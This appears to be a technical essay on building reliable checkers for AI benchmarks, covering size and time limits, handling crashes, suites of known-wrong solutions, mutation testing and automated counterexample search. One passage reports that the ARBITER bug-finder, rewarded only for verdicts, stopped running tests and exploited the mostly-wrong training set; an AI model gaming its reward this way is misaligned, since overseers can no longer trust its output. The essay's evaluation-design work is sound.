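A positive whole number N has ⌊log₁₀ N⌋ + 1 digits, where the brackets mean rounding down. Since log₁₀(aᵇ) = b × log₁₀(a), the number of digits in a power is

digits of aᵇ = ⌊b × log₁₀(a)⌋ + 1.

For 9 to the power 387,420,489, multiplying the exponent by the base-10 logarithm of 9 (about 0.9542425) gives about 369,693,099.6. Rounding down and adding 1 gives 369,693,100 digits. This takes one logarithm and one multiplication, without computing the power itself.

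A checker that allows results of up to 1,000 digits could handle powers like this:

```
MAX_DIGITS = 1000

def power(a, b):      # whole numbers, a >= 2 and b >= 0
    if b > 4 * MAX_DIGITS:
        raise TooLarge
    if b * log10(a) >= MAX_DIGITS:
        raise TooLarge
    return a ** b
```

The separate test on b is needed because b can have up to 1,000 digits, and Python can't multiply such a large whole number by a decimal. The test never rejects a power that the limit allows, because any exponent above 4,000 gives a result with more than 1,000 digits even when the base is only 2.

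For `9**9**9 % 10`, the checker starts with the innermost power, 9⁹. Its estimated size is nine digits, so the checker computes it. The next power is 9 to the 387,420,489. Because that exponent is above 4,000, the checker stops before computing the power or the remainder.

The sizes of sums and products are also easy to estimate. The sum of two positive whole numbers has at most one more digit than the longer number, and their product has at most as many digits as the two numbers combined. For fractions, the checker should track the numerator and denominator separately. The denominator of 1/a + 1/b can be as large as a × b, so adding many small fractions can produce an enormous denominator.

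The limit has to apply to every intermediate result, as the last-digit example shows, so a checker will sometimes reject an expression whose final value is small. With a limit of 1,000 digits, it would reject 10²⁰⁰⁰ ÷ 10¹⁹⁹⁹, which equals 10. This is a reasonable tradeoff for safety, provided that the task statement includes a warning about it.

By default, Python also raises an error when a program converts a whole number with more than 4,300 digits to or from decimal text. The developers added this limit because the conversion time grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. The limit doesn't stop Python from computing 9\*\*9\*\*9; the error comes only when the program tries to print the result.

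The same limit can cause failures that a benchmark designer didn't expect. If a task asks for 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ in full, the answer has 6,021 digits. A correct Python program will fail when it prints the answer, and so will a checker that converts the answer to an integer. The designer can raise the limit or compare the digits as text.

### Evaluation under time and memory caps

Estimates can't cover everything, so the evaluation also needs its own limits. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of research-level physics problems that models answer with short pieces of Python. An answer may be a number, a formula or a function that the checker tests on chosen inputs. The checker allows only a few mathematical libraries and filters out unsafe operations. It then runs each answer in an isolated environment with limited memory and a 30-second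 timeout.

The 30 seconds are clock time, not processor time. A program that waits forever for input uses almost no processor time, so a limit on processor time alone would never stop it. But clock time includes delays caused by other jobs on the machine. A checker can use both, with processor time for the verdict and a more generous limit on clock time as a backup.

CritPt's checker raises the time or memory limit for a problem if the physicist who wrote it specified a higher one. This is sensible because a limit that is ample for evaluating a formula could be far too tight for a numerical simulation. The designer should also run the reference answer through all the limits, since any limit it fails is wrong for the task.

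### Why limits need to be announced

Enforcing a limit that the task doesn't state can cause a checker to reject a correct answer. For example, `9**9**9 % 10` meets every requirement of a task that asks only for a Python expression. If the task also states that no intermediate result may exceed 1,000 digits, the same submission breaks that rule, and the model had a fair chance to submit `9` instead.

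Chang and colleagues report that one model, when asked for a final numeric answer inside a box, gave a mixed number with a unit. The parser doesn't accept units, so the answer counted as missing and therefore wrong, whether or not the number was right. The researchers kept the parser unchanged after seeing the result. This was the fair choice for the comparison they had planned, because changing it then could have favoured one model over another. Mentioning units in the prompt would have been fairer.

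The strict format probably had little effect on the researchers' results. They regraded the models' complete outputs with a more lenient program, which took the last plain number in the text when it found no valid box. This raised the number of correct answers by only one or two per 100 questions. The effect could be much larger on a benchmark where answers come in many forms, so designers should count how many submissions each limit rejects and read some of them.

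### What to record after a crash or time-out

When a program crashes or runs out of time, the checker has no correct result to examine, so it must not accept the submission. Checkers can still do so by accident. One test in the AuraForge comparison was meant to confirm that a program blocks access to forbidden files, but it treated any error as a sign that the program had blocked access. It therefore accepted a solution that allowed the access and then crashed for an unrelated reason.

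A solution can also fail a test and still be recorded as passing. The AuraForge team found 36 such Python solutions when it rechecked its logs, and removed them from the comparison. In some cases, the program that read the logs had missed a summary line in an unusual format. In others, a rule based on the number of failures had accepted the solution. It is safer to accept a submission only if every expected test is recorded as passing, because a rule that only checks for failures will also accept a submission when no tests ran.

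Not every crash is the submission's fault, though. The right verdict depends on what failed:

| What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The submission breaks an announced limit on length, form or size | Reject |
| The submission crashes on a legal input | Reject |
| The submission exceeds the announced time or memory limit on a legal input | Reject |
| The checker crashes or times out on a submission within all the limits | Not judged |
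| The machine fails, or a required program does not start | Not judged |

A "not judged" result is no evidence about whether the submission is correct. Contest checkers have long had a separate verdict for their own failures. Similarly, the AuraForge system never treats a failed installation, a lost connection or a time-out in the surrounding system as evidence about a solution's security, and an execution error leaves the comparison undecided.

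Two timers make it easier to tell the two kinds of time-out apart. An inner timer covers only the submission, and an outer one covers the whole job, including the checker. If the inner timer runs out, the submission was too slow, and if only the outer one does, something else went wrong. In doubtful cases, the designer can run a known correct solution on the same input and machine. If that also times out, the problem is either the limit or the machine.

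If a checker without a size limit runs out of memory on 9\*\*9\*\*9, it isn't clear whether the submission was unreasonable or the checker was badly built. With an announced limit enforced before execution, the checker rejects the submission for a stated reason, and any crash that still occurs is a fault in the checker.

The checker should retry a submission it could not judge. If it still can't judge the submission, the designer has to decide how to count it. Suppose a checker accepts 668 of 1,000 submissions, rejects 300 and can't judge 32. The share it would have accepted if it could judge them all lies between 66.8 and 70.0 percent. Leaving out the 32 gives 668/968, or 69.0 percent, but that is a good estimate only if the 32 are much like the rest.

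Excluding submissions that time out can bias a benchmark, because time-outs seldom occur at random. *Beyond the Verdict* describes training a bug-finding system with a 30-minute limit per run and excluding the runs that exceeded it. Over 50 training steps, the median response grew from about 22,600 to 29,500 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. The share of aborted runs rose from 13.6 to 26.6 percent, nearly all of them because of the time limit. If a benchmark silently dropped such cases, it would remove long responses more often than short ones, which could favour some models. A benchmark should therefore publish the number of unjudged submissions for each model. If a task causes many of them, the designer should repair it or remove it for every model.

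### What limits before execution cannot catch

Limits on length and form work well for numbers and simple expressions but are much weaker for programs, because a program of two short lines can run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop, so a checker that runs submitted programs will always need a time limit.

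Loops also defeat the size estimate. This program contains no powers, and every number written in it is small:

```
x = 9
for i in range(30):
    x = x * x
```

Each pass roughly doubles the number of digits in x, so after 30 passes x would have about a billion digits. A checker can estimate the size of each product while the program runs, but scanning the code for large exponents beforehand would not catch this growth.

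The cow program also passes every check of this kind. Its source code is short, its input is legal and its output is a single small number. That loop makes the program slow only when one group is very large, and the checker has to run the program on such an input to detect this.

An input within the size limit can still take too long to check. Suppose a task asks for a number with certain prime factors and allows up to 1,000 digits. If a model submits a 300-digit number, a checker that tries to factor it on an ordinary computer could run for years. The designer can avoid this by requiring the prime factors as part of the answer. The checker then only has to multiply them and confirm that each one is prime, which is fast for numbers of this size.

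## Suites of known-wrong solutions

A test suite can include boundary values, ties and large inputs and still accept a common wrong solution. The most direct way to find out is to write that solution and run it. Designers can collect such programs in a negative test suite, a set of known-wrong solutions that the checker must reject. (Wrong inputs and outputs can serve in the same way to test validators and checkers.)

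### Writing the shortcuts out

Suppose a task gives some coin values and an amount. A program must print the smallest number of coins that add up to the amount, or −1 if no combination does, and it may use each value any number of times. The designer lists the shortcuts and slips a solver might fall into, writes each one as a complete program, and notes in advance which test should reject it and how:

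| Wrong solution | Coins | Amount | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the largest coin that fits | 1, 3, 4 | 6 | Prints 3 instead of 2 |
| Uses each coin value at most once | 5 | 10 | Prints −1 instead of 2 |
| Prints 0 when no combination works | 4, 6 | 7 | Prints 0 instead of −1 |
| Tries every sequence of coins | 1, 2, 3 | 10,000 | Runs out of time |

The program that always takes the largest coin that fits is the most tempting of these wrong solutions because it gives the right answer for everyday coins such as 1, 5, 10 and 25. A test suite that used only those coin values would accept it.

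The designer then runs every program on the whole suite and admits the task only if the results match the notes. If a supposedly wrong solution passes, the suite needs another test, unless no legal input can make the solution fail. In that case, the solution is correct under the task's limits. For example, always taking the largest coin that fits would be a valid method if the statement allowed only the coins 1, 5, 10 and 25.

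Rejecting a known-wrong program doesn't prove that the tests catch its intended mistake, because the program can fail for another reason. Suppose the largest-coin program also crashes when the amount is 0, and the tests include that amount. The checker rejects the program, but the tests may still include no coin set for which the shortcut gives a wrong answer. In that case, the checker would accept a version that doesn't crash. Similarly, the program that tries every sequence is likely to exceed Python's limit on nested calls and crash, which doesn't show whether the time limit is tight enough.

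Looking at each test's result separately exposes most of these cases. A good further check is to correct only the intended fault. If the checker then accepts the program, that fault was the only reason for the rejection.

Some recent benchmarks require this procedure before including a task. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark of work on websites, includes a task only if a reference solution passes every check and a deliberately bad solution fails. All 479 pairs of solutions therefore meet this condition.

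*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of work in professional engineering software, also requires checkers to accept valid alternatives to the reference solution. The task authors label each sample as valid or defective before the checker runs, and a second person reviews the labels without seeing the checker's verdicts, because knowing a verdict can easily bias someone toward agreeing with it. In an audit, the checkers accepted all 85 alternative solutions and rejected all the defective samples. But the defective samples were crude, consisting of empty submissions and reports that stated results without supporting files.

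A checker that rejects an empty submission may still accept wrong solutions. *Veritas* (2026) examined airline and banking tasks in which an AI agent works with a database. It built near-misses by mechanically altering the reference solution's actions. On 33 tasks, the official checker rejected a do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss. On average, it caught 53 percent of the near-misses for these tasks. On another 24 tasks, the reference solution never changes the database, so the checker could not tell a correct run from one that did nothing.

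### How contests store wrong solutions

Programming contests have a standard place for such programs. In the Kattis format, a problem package includes sample submissions, sorted into folders by the result each must get:

| Folder | Required result |
|---|---|
| accepted | Passes every test |
| wrong_answer | Gives a wrong answer on at least one test |
| time_limit_exceeded | Is too slow on at least one test, with a safety margin |
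| run_time_error | Crashes on at least one test |
| rejected | Fails overall, for any reason |
| brute_force | Crashes or runs out of time on at least one test |

Only the "accepted" folder must contain a program. The "brute_force" folder is part of the 2025 version of the format, which Kattis' *Directory structure* describes.

In the documentation's small example, a program must read a number and print that number plus one. Kattis supplies a wrong program that subtracts one and a program that crashes because it tries to add one to a piece of text. These programs show how the folders work, but almost any test would reject them.

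A fuller example, for the problem "heightprofile", lists four correct programs, six wrong ones and five slow ones. One of the wrong programs is named "unstable-sort", after a kind of sorting that can change the order of tied items. The names of the slow programs all contain "n2k", which suggests a running time proportional to n²k. Two end in "sse", the name of a set of processor instructions that handle several numbers at once. The setters apparently wanted to be sure that the slow method would fail even when carefully coded.

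The slow samples also keep the time limit from being too long. If a package has none, its setters can choose a limit far longer than it should be without breaking any rule.

The folders specify how a program must fail, but not why. A program in "wrong_answer" needs to give a wrong answer on only one test, and may crash or run out of time on others. If its author meant it to check the tie-breaking rule, a wrong answer on an unrelated test would still satisfy the format. The format allows a description file for each test, which setters can use to name the sample programs that the test should reject.

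Keeping known-wrong solutions in the package also protects against later mistakes. If someone deletes the only test with a tie, rerunning these solutions will show that a wrong one now passes. Kattis distributes a tool, verifyproblem, that runs a complete check on a package.

### Seven admission rules for engineering problems

The same approach works when the answer is a set of numbers instead of a program. Yang and Wang generate their mechanics problems automatically and keep one only if it passes a series of rules:

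| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R1 | Two independent solution methods agree to one part in a million on every number, and exactly on every category |
| R2 | The ratio that decides the outcome is at least 5 percent from the value where the outcome changes |
| R3 | The problem has the outcome that the generator was asked to produce |
| R4 | The written solution reproduces the first method's numbers to one part in a million |
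| R5 | Every core shortcut misses at least one answer by more than 10 percent, ten times the basic tolerance |
| R6 | Every other reading of the statement gives answers within a third of the tolerance |
| R7 | No answer is too sensitive to small changes in the given values |

The first four rules apply to all the problems. The last three apply only to a harder set of problems, each of which combines two kinds of behaviour that textbook shortcuts treat separately. For example, a beam may spring back under a light load but stay bent under a heavy one.

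R5 is the negative test. One problem concerns a thin curved strip, clamped at both ends and pushed in the middle until it snaps through. A common shortcut describes the strip's shape with a single wave. In one trial problem, this shortcut gave the critical force to within 0.3 percent, inside the 1 percent tolerance, so a benchmark that asked only for the force would have accepted it. But its value for the bending moment at the clamp was off by 68 percent, so asking for both quantities exposes the error.

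R6 protects correct solvers from failing because of an ambiguous problem statement. If the statement is unclear about whether a length is measured to the edge or the centre of a support, the two readings may give slightly different answers. A careful solver passes with either reading if the answers differ by at most a third of the tolerance.

R7 keeps the tolerance small enough for R5 to work. The researchers define an answer's sensitivity, κ, as the percentage by which it changes when the most influential given value changes by 1 percent. The tolerance is the larger of 1 percent and 0.1 × κ percent, which allows for small rounding differences in sensitive problems. R7 limits κ to 50, so the tolerance is never more than 5 percent. A shortcut that is off by more than 10 percent therefore misses by at least twice the tolerance. (Quantities near zero are an exception, because some have a fixed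 minimum tolerance.)

### Where wrong solutions come from

Before anyone attempts a task, its authors can write wrong solutions that use the shortcuts they predict. They also know what each solution is supposed to test. The weakness is that solvers make mistakes nobody predicted.

Yang and Wang's results show how large that gap can be. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to solve 12 of the 25 harder problems, and seven of its answers matched a named shortcut. Claude Opus 4.8 failed six, and only one of those answers matched a shortcut. The two weakest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the problems, and 24 of Haiku 4.5's answers and 22 of gpt-oss-120b's matched no predicted mistake. The Sonnet 5 result probably overstates how well the predictions work, because the researchers had used that model's failures to choose the types of problem.

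Unpredicted mistakes do less harm in this benchmark than they would in a programming task, where a wrong program can pass every test. Here, a wrong number usually differs from the right one by more than the tolerance, whatever caused the error.

Broad predictions of how solutions will go wrong hold up better than specific ones. In *SWE-bench Science*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed hidden tests of scientific software repairs to catch three kinds of bad repair: hard-coded answers, rules of thumb that only appear to fix the problem, and incomplete fixes. Of 639 failed repairs by eight AI agents, about a third were incomplete fixes, and another 15 percent addressed the wrong cause or only a visible symptom. The best agent averaged 97 percent on the public tests and 75 percent on the hidden ones, so the public tests alone would have missed many of these faults.

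Popular contest problems have thousands of failed submissions, which include mistakes that no author would think of. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* collects 200 failed submissions for each of 500 Codeforces problems. But a new task has no submissions yet. A collection of rejected submissions also leaves out the wrong programs that the existing tests accept, because those are labeled "correct".

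AI models can attempt a task as soon as it is written, and they are the kind of solver the benchmark will measure. Their mistakes can differ from people's, as shown by the higher share of slow programs in He and colleagues' data.

Tests can accept far more of a strong model's wrong programs than of a weak model's, as Iyengar found on HumanEval. A suite built from a weak model's failures could therefore make the tests seem much more reliable than they would be against a strong model. The most useful wrong programs are those that pass the current tests, and finding them requires a person or a second checking method.

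The easiest way to get wrong solutions is to make small automatic changes to a correct program. A computer can produce thousands this way without any solvers, but it is less certain that they resemble real mistakes.

### Mutation testing

Richard Lipton proposed the idea of making small errors in a program on purpose as a student in 1971. He developed it with Richard DeMillo and Frederick Sayward in a 1978 paper, *Hints on Test Data Selection*. A tool makes many faulty versions of a correct program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch.

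Here are five mutants of the correct program for the position task, which prints the first position of the largest value in a list. The right-hand column gives one of the six tests from the beginning of the report that catches each:

| Change | Caught by |
|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | [7, 7, 1] |
| `range(1, n)` becomes `range(1, n - 1)` | [1, 2, 3] |
| `range(1, n)` becomes `range(2, n)` | [1, 5, 2] |
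| `best = 0` becomes `best = 1` | [3, 1, 2] |
| `range(1, n)` becomes `range(0, n)` | No test |

The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, so their errors tend to be small. The second, which DeMillo and colleagues called the coupling effect, is that tests that catch all the small errors will catch most of the larger ones. The second assumption is plausible because a program with a large error usually goes wrong on many inputs, and a varied set of tests is likely to include some of them.

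The coupling effect doesn't always hold, even on a task this simple. The six tests catch every mutant in the table that can be caught, but they accept the program that starts its running maximum at −1,000, which gives the wrong answer when every number in the list is below −1,000. No single small change to the correct program produces that mistake, because the correct program doesn't store a starting value. The largest-coin shortcut in the coin task is also a different method rather than a small change to the correct one. Designers who use mutation testing should therefore still write the main shortcuts by hand.

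The last mutant in the table begins by comparing the first value with itself, which changes nothing, so it prints the right answer for every list. No test can or should catch such a mutant, which is called equivalent. The tests catch all four wrong mutants but score only 80 percent, because the equivalent one is counted among the five. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so a person may have to examine each mutant the tests miss.

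Li and colleagues used mutation testing to check the inputs in DatalogBench, whose tasks require writing sets of logical rules. They altered the reference programs by deleting a rule, deleting a condition from a rule, or connecting a variable to the wrong column of a table. For example, a program might have one rule for towns joined by a direct road and another for towns reachable through other towns. Deleting the second rule doesn't change the output on a map with a single road, so a test needs at least two roads in a row to detect the deletion.

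The three kinds of change produced 1,948 mutants, of which 1,521 compiled. The benchmark's inputs caught 1,440 of those, or 94.7 percent. The first set of inputs for each task caught only 1,246 (81.9 percent), and the additional sets caught the other 194. That is a substantial gain given that the benchmark averages fewer than two input sets per task.

The 94.7 percent is partly a result of the team having selected the inputs using the same kinds of mutant. The researchers therefore tried five further kinds of change, and the inputs caught 693 of 800 mutants (86.6 percent). The inputs did worst on changes to comparisons, such as < in place of ≤, catching only 77 of 124. This fits the earlier evidence that tests often miss exact boundaries.

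Both scores are minimums because the team left possible equivalents in the totals. Of the 70 survivors in the first group, an automatic check identified 13 as equivalent, and nobody examined the other 57 individually. If all 70 were equivalent, the first score would rise to 99.2 percent. Under the same assumption, the second would rise to 97.7 percent.

A mutation score also can't replace the true negative rate on real submissions, since models don't make mistakes by altering one symbol of the reference program. It does help designers find gaps in their tests. A surviving `<` mutant, for instance, points to a missing boundary test. SWE-ABS applies the idea to software patches, and known-wrong results can test formal specifications in a similar way.

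### Why near-duplicates inflate the rejection rate

Most failed contest submissions are easy to reject. In the Codeforces collection, 20 test inputs from the best model, Qwen3-32B, caught 95.7 percent of the wrong programs, compared with 97.2 percent for human experts' inputs. A single general input caught 50.8 percent.

The researchers also showed the models one wrong program at a time and asked for an input that would make it fail. Qwen3-32B succeeded 43.8 percent of the time, while two human experts succeeded 93.3 percent of the time on a sample of 20 problems. The model did slightly worse when shown a specific program than when writing one input for all of them. The targeted task used a selected subset of the programs, which may explain part of the difference. But the results suggest that catching a large share of wrong programs requires little understanding of any one of them.

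A table of programs against tests makes the reason clearer. Suppose someone has collected ten wrong programs for the position task. One is the zero-start program, which mishandles negative numbers, and one is the short-loop program, which skips the final element. The other eight are versions of the last-tie program, which prints the last of several tied positions. In the table, 1 means that the program fails the test:

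| Programs | [-4, -2, -9] | [7, 7, 1] | [1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-start (one program) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last-tie (eight programs) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Short-loop (one program) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A suite with only the middle test rejects eight of the ten programs, or 80 percent. If the collection had one program of each kind, the same suite would reject one of three, or 33 percent. The suite misses the same two kinds of mistake in both cases, but it looks stronger in the first because eight programs repeat the mistake it catches.

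Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, used tables like this to build TC-Bench, a benchmark of methods for generating tests. For each problem, they calculate the table's rank, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank here is three, because the eight last-tie rows are identical and count once. The number of wrong programs TC-Bench keeps for each problem is equal to the rank.

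The rank also limits the number of tests needed. If a program passes a set of tests whose columns are independent and equal in number to the rank, it must pass every other test in the table. A suite of that size can therefore reject every program in the table, though fewer tests may be enough. For example, the list [-3, -1, -1] exposes both the zero-start and last-tie programs.

Many different selections of rows can satisfy the rank condition, so the researchers look for one whose programs fail in different places. They measure the similarity of two programs as

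similarity = tests that both fail ÷ tests that at least one fails.

Suppose one program fails only test 3, another fails tests 2 and 3, and a third fails only test 2. The rank is two. Choosing the first two programs gives a similarity of 1/2, while choosing the first and third gives 0, which is better. The algorithm starts with a random valid selection and swaps programs in and out as long as this lowers the average similarity. It repeats the search from many random starting points and keeps the best result.

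### From half a million programs to 9,347

To build TC-Bench, Luo and colleagues began with 1,763 contest problems that had complete test results for 554,056 wrong programs. They kept only C++ programs that the contest sites had marked as giving wrong answers. They removed programs that failed more than 80 percent of the tests, because nearly any test suite would reject those. They also removed problems in which a single test caught every wrong program and problems with a rank below five. After they cleaned up the problem statements, the benchmark had 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, or about 11 per problem.

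The team then tried five ways of generating tests with 13 language models. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with the method of He and colleagues, rejected 62.96 percent of the wrong programs. The models were current in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The low score is largely due to how the wrong programs were selected. On a sample of 100 problems, one method rejected nearly all of the wrong programs in the unfiltered collection but only just over half of those in TC-Bench, from which the researchers had removed the common and easy mistakes. The 40 percent acceptance rate therefore applies to this filtered collection rather than to ordinary wrong submissions, but it does show that the generated tests miss many of the rarer mistakes.

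The source of the expected answers also made a large difference. The two methods that took them from a correct program did best. The other three had to work the answers out, and none rejected more than 36 percent with any of the main models. One likely reason is that the researchers discarded every test that a correct program failed, which left these methods with fewer usable tests.

Simpler ways of choosing wrong programs worked less well. A random sample of 20 per problem gave scores much like those for the full collection, because it had the same common mistakes in roughly the same proportions. Choosing five programs that each pass at least 60 percent of the tests gave lower scores, but some problems have a rank of nearly 30, and five programs can't represent that many patterns of failure.

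The rank can undercount distinct mistakes. If a program fails exactly the tests that two other programs fail between them, its row is the sum of theirs, so it adds nothing to the rank even if its mistake is new. Two programs with different mistakes can also have identical rows because no official test separates them, so the official tests limit how varied the selection can be. The rank is still clearly better than a count of every submission, and designers can get much of the benefit by grouping programs that fail the same tests and counting each group once.

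### What a perfect score does not show

A checker that rejects every program in a negative test suite can still accept wrong programs that aren't in it. The remaining risk depends on how the suite's programs were chosen. If they were a random sample of the wrong solutions that models will submit, n rejections and no acceptances would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that the false-accept rate is below about 3/n. For the 479 bad solutions in ProductWebBench, that limit would be about 0.6 percent.

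But authors don't choose wrong solutions at random, and they keep improving the tests until every wrong solution fails. *ProductWebBench* also used AI models to audit the checker's verdicts on real submissions, which put the false-accept rate at 4.4 percent, with a plausible range of 2.5 to 7.5 percent. The audit examined individual checks instead of whole tasks, and the judges may have made mistakes, so this rate isn't strictly comparable with the checker's perfect record on the authors' own wrong solutions. Even so, that record was clearly a poor guide to how the checker would handle real submissions.

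Collections of rejected submissions have a similar limit, because they contain only programs that the official tests caught. A score of 100 percent on TC-Bench therefore would not show that a test generator can catch wrong programs that the official tests miss. Such a collection would exclude, for example, the 906 wrong programs that Xie and colleagues found among accepted AtCoder submissions.

A perfect score on a suite of known-wrong solutions also does not show that a checker accepts correct ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) studied checkers written by AI agents and found that wrongful rejections were concentrated in checkers that rejected everything. Of 16 faulty checkers it examined closely, eight had never fully accepted a correct solution in their own trial runs. The other eight had accepted some, but only because those solutions happened to avoid the faulty rule. Benchmarks therefore need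 to pair the suite with correct solutions that differ in method and style.

Designers can get a fairer estimate of how well their tests catch wrong solutions by setting some wrong solutions aside while they choose the tests. The ones set aside should contain different mistakes from the rest, since a near-copy of a program that the tests already reject would reveal little. If one of them passes the finished tests, the designer should add a test that rejects it, but that solution is then no longer independent evidence.

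## Strengthening an existing test suite by searching for counterexamples

A negative test suite contains only solutions already known to be wrong. To find wrong solutions that pass unnoticed, designers can search for a legal input on which an accepted program fails. Programming contests have long made this search competitive. In many Codeforces rounds, contestants can read rivals' programs that have passed the preliminary tests and submit inputs meant to break them. Codeforces calls a successful attempt a hack and adds the input to its tests, so other submissions have to pass it too.

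Hacks expose mistakes that the setters' own tests miss. One collection used in *Beyond the Verdict* consists of 1,046 submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site, that passed the standard tests before another user's hack exposed a fault.

### Three conditions for a successful hack

*CodeHacker* automates the search with a language model. It counts an input as a successful hack only if three conditions hold:

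1. A validator confirms that the input is legal.
2. The reference solution handles the input correctly and within the limits.
3. The target program gives a wrong answer, crashes, or exceeds the time or memory limit.

The program for the position task that starts its running maximum at −1,000 prints 0 on [-5000, -2000]. The reference solution prints 1, so the hack succeeds. The program also prints 0 on [-5000000000, -2000000000], but the task's constraints rule out numbers below minus one billion, so this failure is not evidence that the program is wrong.

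The second condition rules out inputs without a trustworthy answer, such as a list so long that the reference solution runs out of time. It gives little protection if the reference solution is wrong. For example, if the reference printed the last of several tied positions, every correct program would appear to fail on [7, 7, 1]. Xie and colleagues reduce this risk by taking the expected output from eight accepted solutions instead of one.

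A search can also work without a reference solution. Ma and colleagues train a model to find valid inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. A disagreement alone doesn't show which program is wrong, or whether either one is.

### Reading a program for its weak point

*CodeHacker* draws its targets from about 6,000 submissions that are labeled wrong but pass the tests in CodeContests+. The system first repairs the validators and checkers it relies on. A language model then reads the problem and the target's code, predicts where the program might fail, and tests the prediction by running the program. For example, to test whether a program mishandles disconnected graphs, it runs the program on a graph of two isolated vertices.

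The model can also do exact arithmetic in Python. Suppose a program stores the number of ways to choose n items from 2n in a signed 64-bit variable. The variable can hold that number for n = 33 but overflows at n = 34, so n = 34 is an obvious input to try.

The system next writes programs that generate full-sized inputs. Stress inputs push sizes to their limits and use extreme shapes, such as a graph with every possible edge. Targeted inputs are based on the guess about the code. A separate generator handles programs that compare long texts by a short numerical fingerprint, which two different texts can share. Only about 0.4 percent of submissions compared texts this way, and the generator broke all of them. If an attempt fails, the model receives the result and revises its input.

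With GPT-5-Mini as the model, the system broke 51.4 percent of its targets. Without the revisions, the rate fell to 46.6 percent. Removing either the code analysis or the stress inputs lowered the rate by less than two points. The choice of model mattered much more. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8 percent of the targets, but only 23.8 percent with its reasoning mode off.

The successful inputs greatly strengthened the tests. The study measured both rates on 1,000 problems with ordinary checkers and 1,000 with purpose-built ones:

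| Checker | Test suite | True negative rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CodeContests+ | 85.72% | 96.02% |
| Ordinary | With hacks added | 96.31% | 95.86% |
| Purpose-built | CodeContests+ | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| Purpose-built | With hacks added | 96.05% | 96.38% |

False accepts fell by about three quarters on both sets. However, the search's targets came from the same collection of submissions, so the 96 percent rate partly reflects how many known programs the search found counterexamples for. The improvement on new wrong programs could be smaller.

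Model scores fell by less. On the stricter tests, five model configurations lost between 1.7 and 3.5 percentage points, and the weakest lost the most. Gemini-3.0-Flash had led GPT-5-Mini by 78.6 to 78.4 percent but now trailed it by 76.5 to 76.7. A lead of 0.2 points is two problems in a thousand and could easily be chance, so this reversal is weak evidence for *CodeHacker*'s claim that GPT-5-Mini is more robust.

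### When a program labeled "correct" fails

Adding the hacks also lowered the true positive rate, but *CodeHacker* argues that the newly rejected programs had been wrongly labeled correct. The table shows a drop of 0.16 points on one set of problems and 0.24 on the other, or at most about one in 400 of the programs labeled correct. Even if all of these programs were correct, the loss would be small next to the gain of more than ten points in the true negative rate. The original CodeContests tests accept 99 percent of the "correct" programs on problems with ordinary checkers, and most of the drop from that rate occurred before the hacks were added.

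The argument is plausible, because at least 4.4 percent of the accepted submissions in the AtCoder audit by Xie and colleagues were wrong. On a collection with that many wrong labels, a perfect checker would have a true positive rate of at most 95.6 percent.

But in the same audit, some of the new failures were the tester's mistakes. One agent's tests produced 729 repeatable failures among accepted submissions. The researchers withdrew 140 of these (19 percent), 125 because the expected output was wrong and 15 because the outputs differed only by rounding. Of the 125 wrong expected outputs, 123 belonged to a single problem, so one bad reference answer can account for a large part of a drop in the true positive rate.

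Wu and colleagues describe a similar check in which automatically generated tests found unexpected behaviour in 16 of 257 Java patches that earlier researchers had judged correct. On closer inspection, ten of these cases were real faults and six were false alarms.

For *CodeHacker*, expert programmers reviewed 600 of the generated inputs and found that all were legal and made their target programs fail. Those programs were already labeled "wrong", so the review doesn't show whether programs labeled "correct" that fail the new tests are actually wrong. Reading a sample of those failing "correct" programs would settle this. Programs that fail only by running out of time need particular care. Xie and colleagues excluded them from their count because they couldn't know how much running time the problem setters meant to allow.

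### Why removing illegal inputs lowered the score

In one step of the same experiment, the researchers removed illegal inputs from the existing tests. This improved the tests, but they rejected slightly fewer wrong programs, with the true negative rate falling from 82.18 to 82.08 percent.

Suppose a suite for the position task includes the empty list, which is illegal, but no list with a tie. A last-tie program that begins by reading the first value will crash on the empty list, so the checker rejects it. Once the designer removes the empty list, the program passes, which reveals that the suite never tested how it handles ties. Correct programs can also crash on the empty list, so removing it should raise the true positive rate. In the experiment, that rate rose from 95.34 to 95.50 percent.

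Designers should remove illegal inputs before they measure how strong a test suite is. Otherwise, they will compare the improved suite with a baseline that rejected some solutions only because they failed on illegal inputs.

### Rewarding evidence, and what a failed search is worth

*CodeHacker* targets programs already known to be wrong, but a designer checking accepted programs usually doesn't know which ones are wrong. *Beyond the Verdict* trains a bug-finding system, ARBITER, for this harder case. ARBITER receives a problem statement and one program that may or may not be correct, and it can run its own experiments. It must then return a verdict, an explanation and, if it finds a likely fault, a short script that prints an input to expose it.

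The researchers first tried rewarding the model only for correct verdicts. Because 85 percent of the training programs were wrong, the model could earn most of the reward without testing anything. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56 and 58 percent.

The final scheme gives most of the reward for a working counterexample. For a wrong program, the parts add up to 1:

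| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The verdict is that the program is wrong | 0.05 |
| The script runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| The predicted kind of failure is right | 0.05 |

A correct program has no counterexample, so the model gets the full reward for accepting it. The model gets an extra 0.10 for finding a counterexample to a program that the official tests had accepted.

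Without tools or training, the model could break 16.10 percent of the wrong programs. The ability to run code raised that share to 40.61 percent, and training raised it further to 62.67 percent, so the two helped about equally.

Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove a program correct, any more than passing a fixed test suite does. ARBITER found a breaking input for only 51 percent of the 1,046 hacked submissions, all of which were wrong. The best model in the comparison reached 77 percent.

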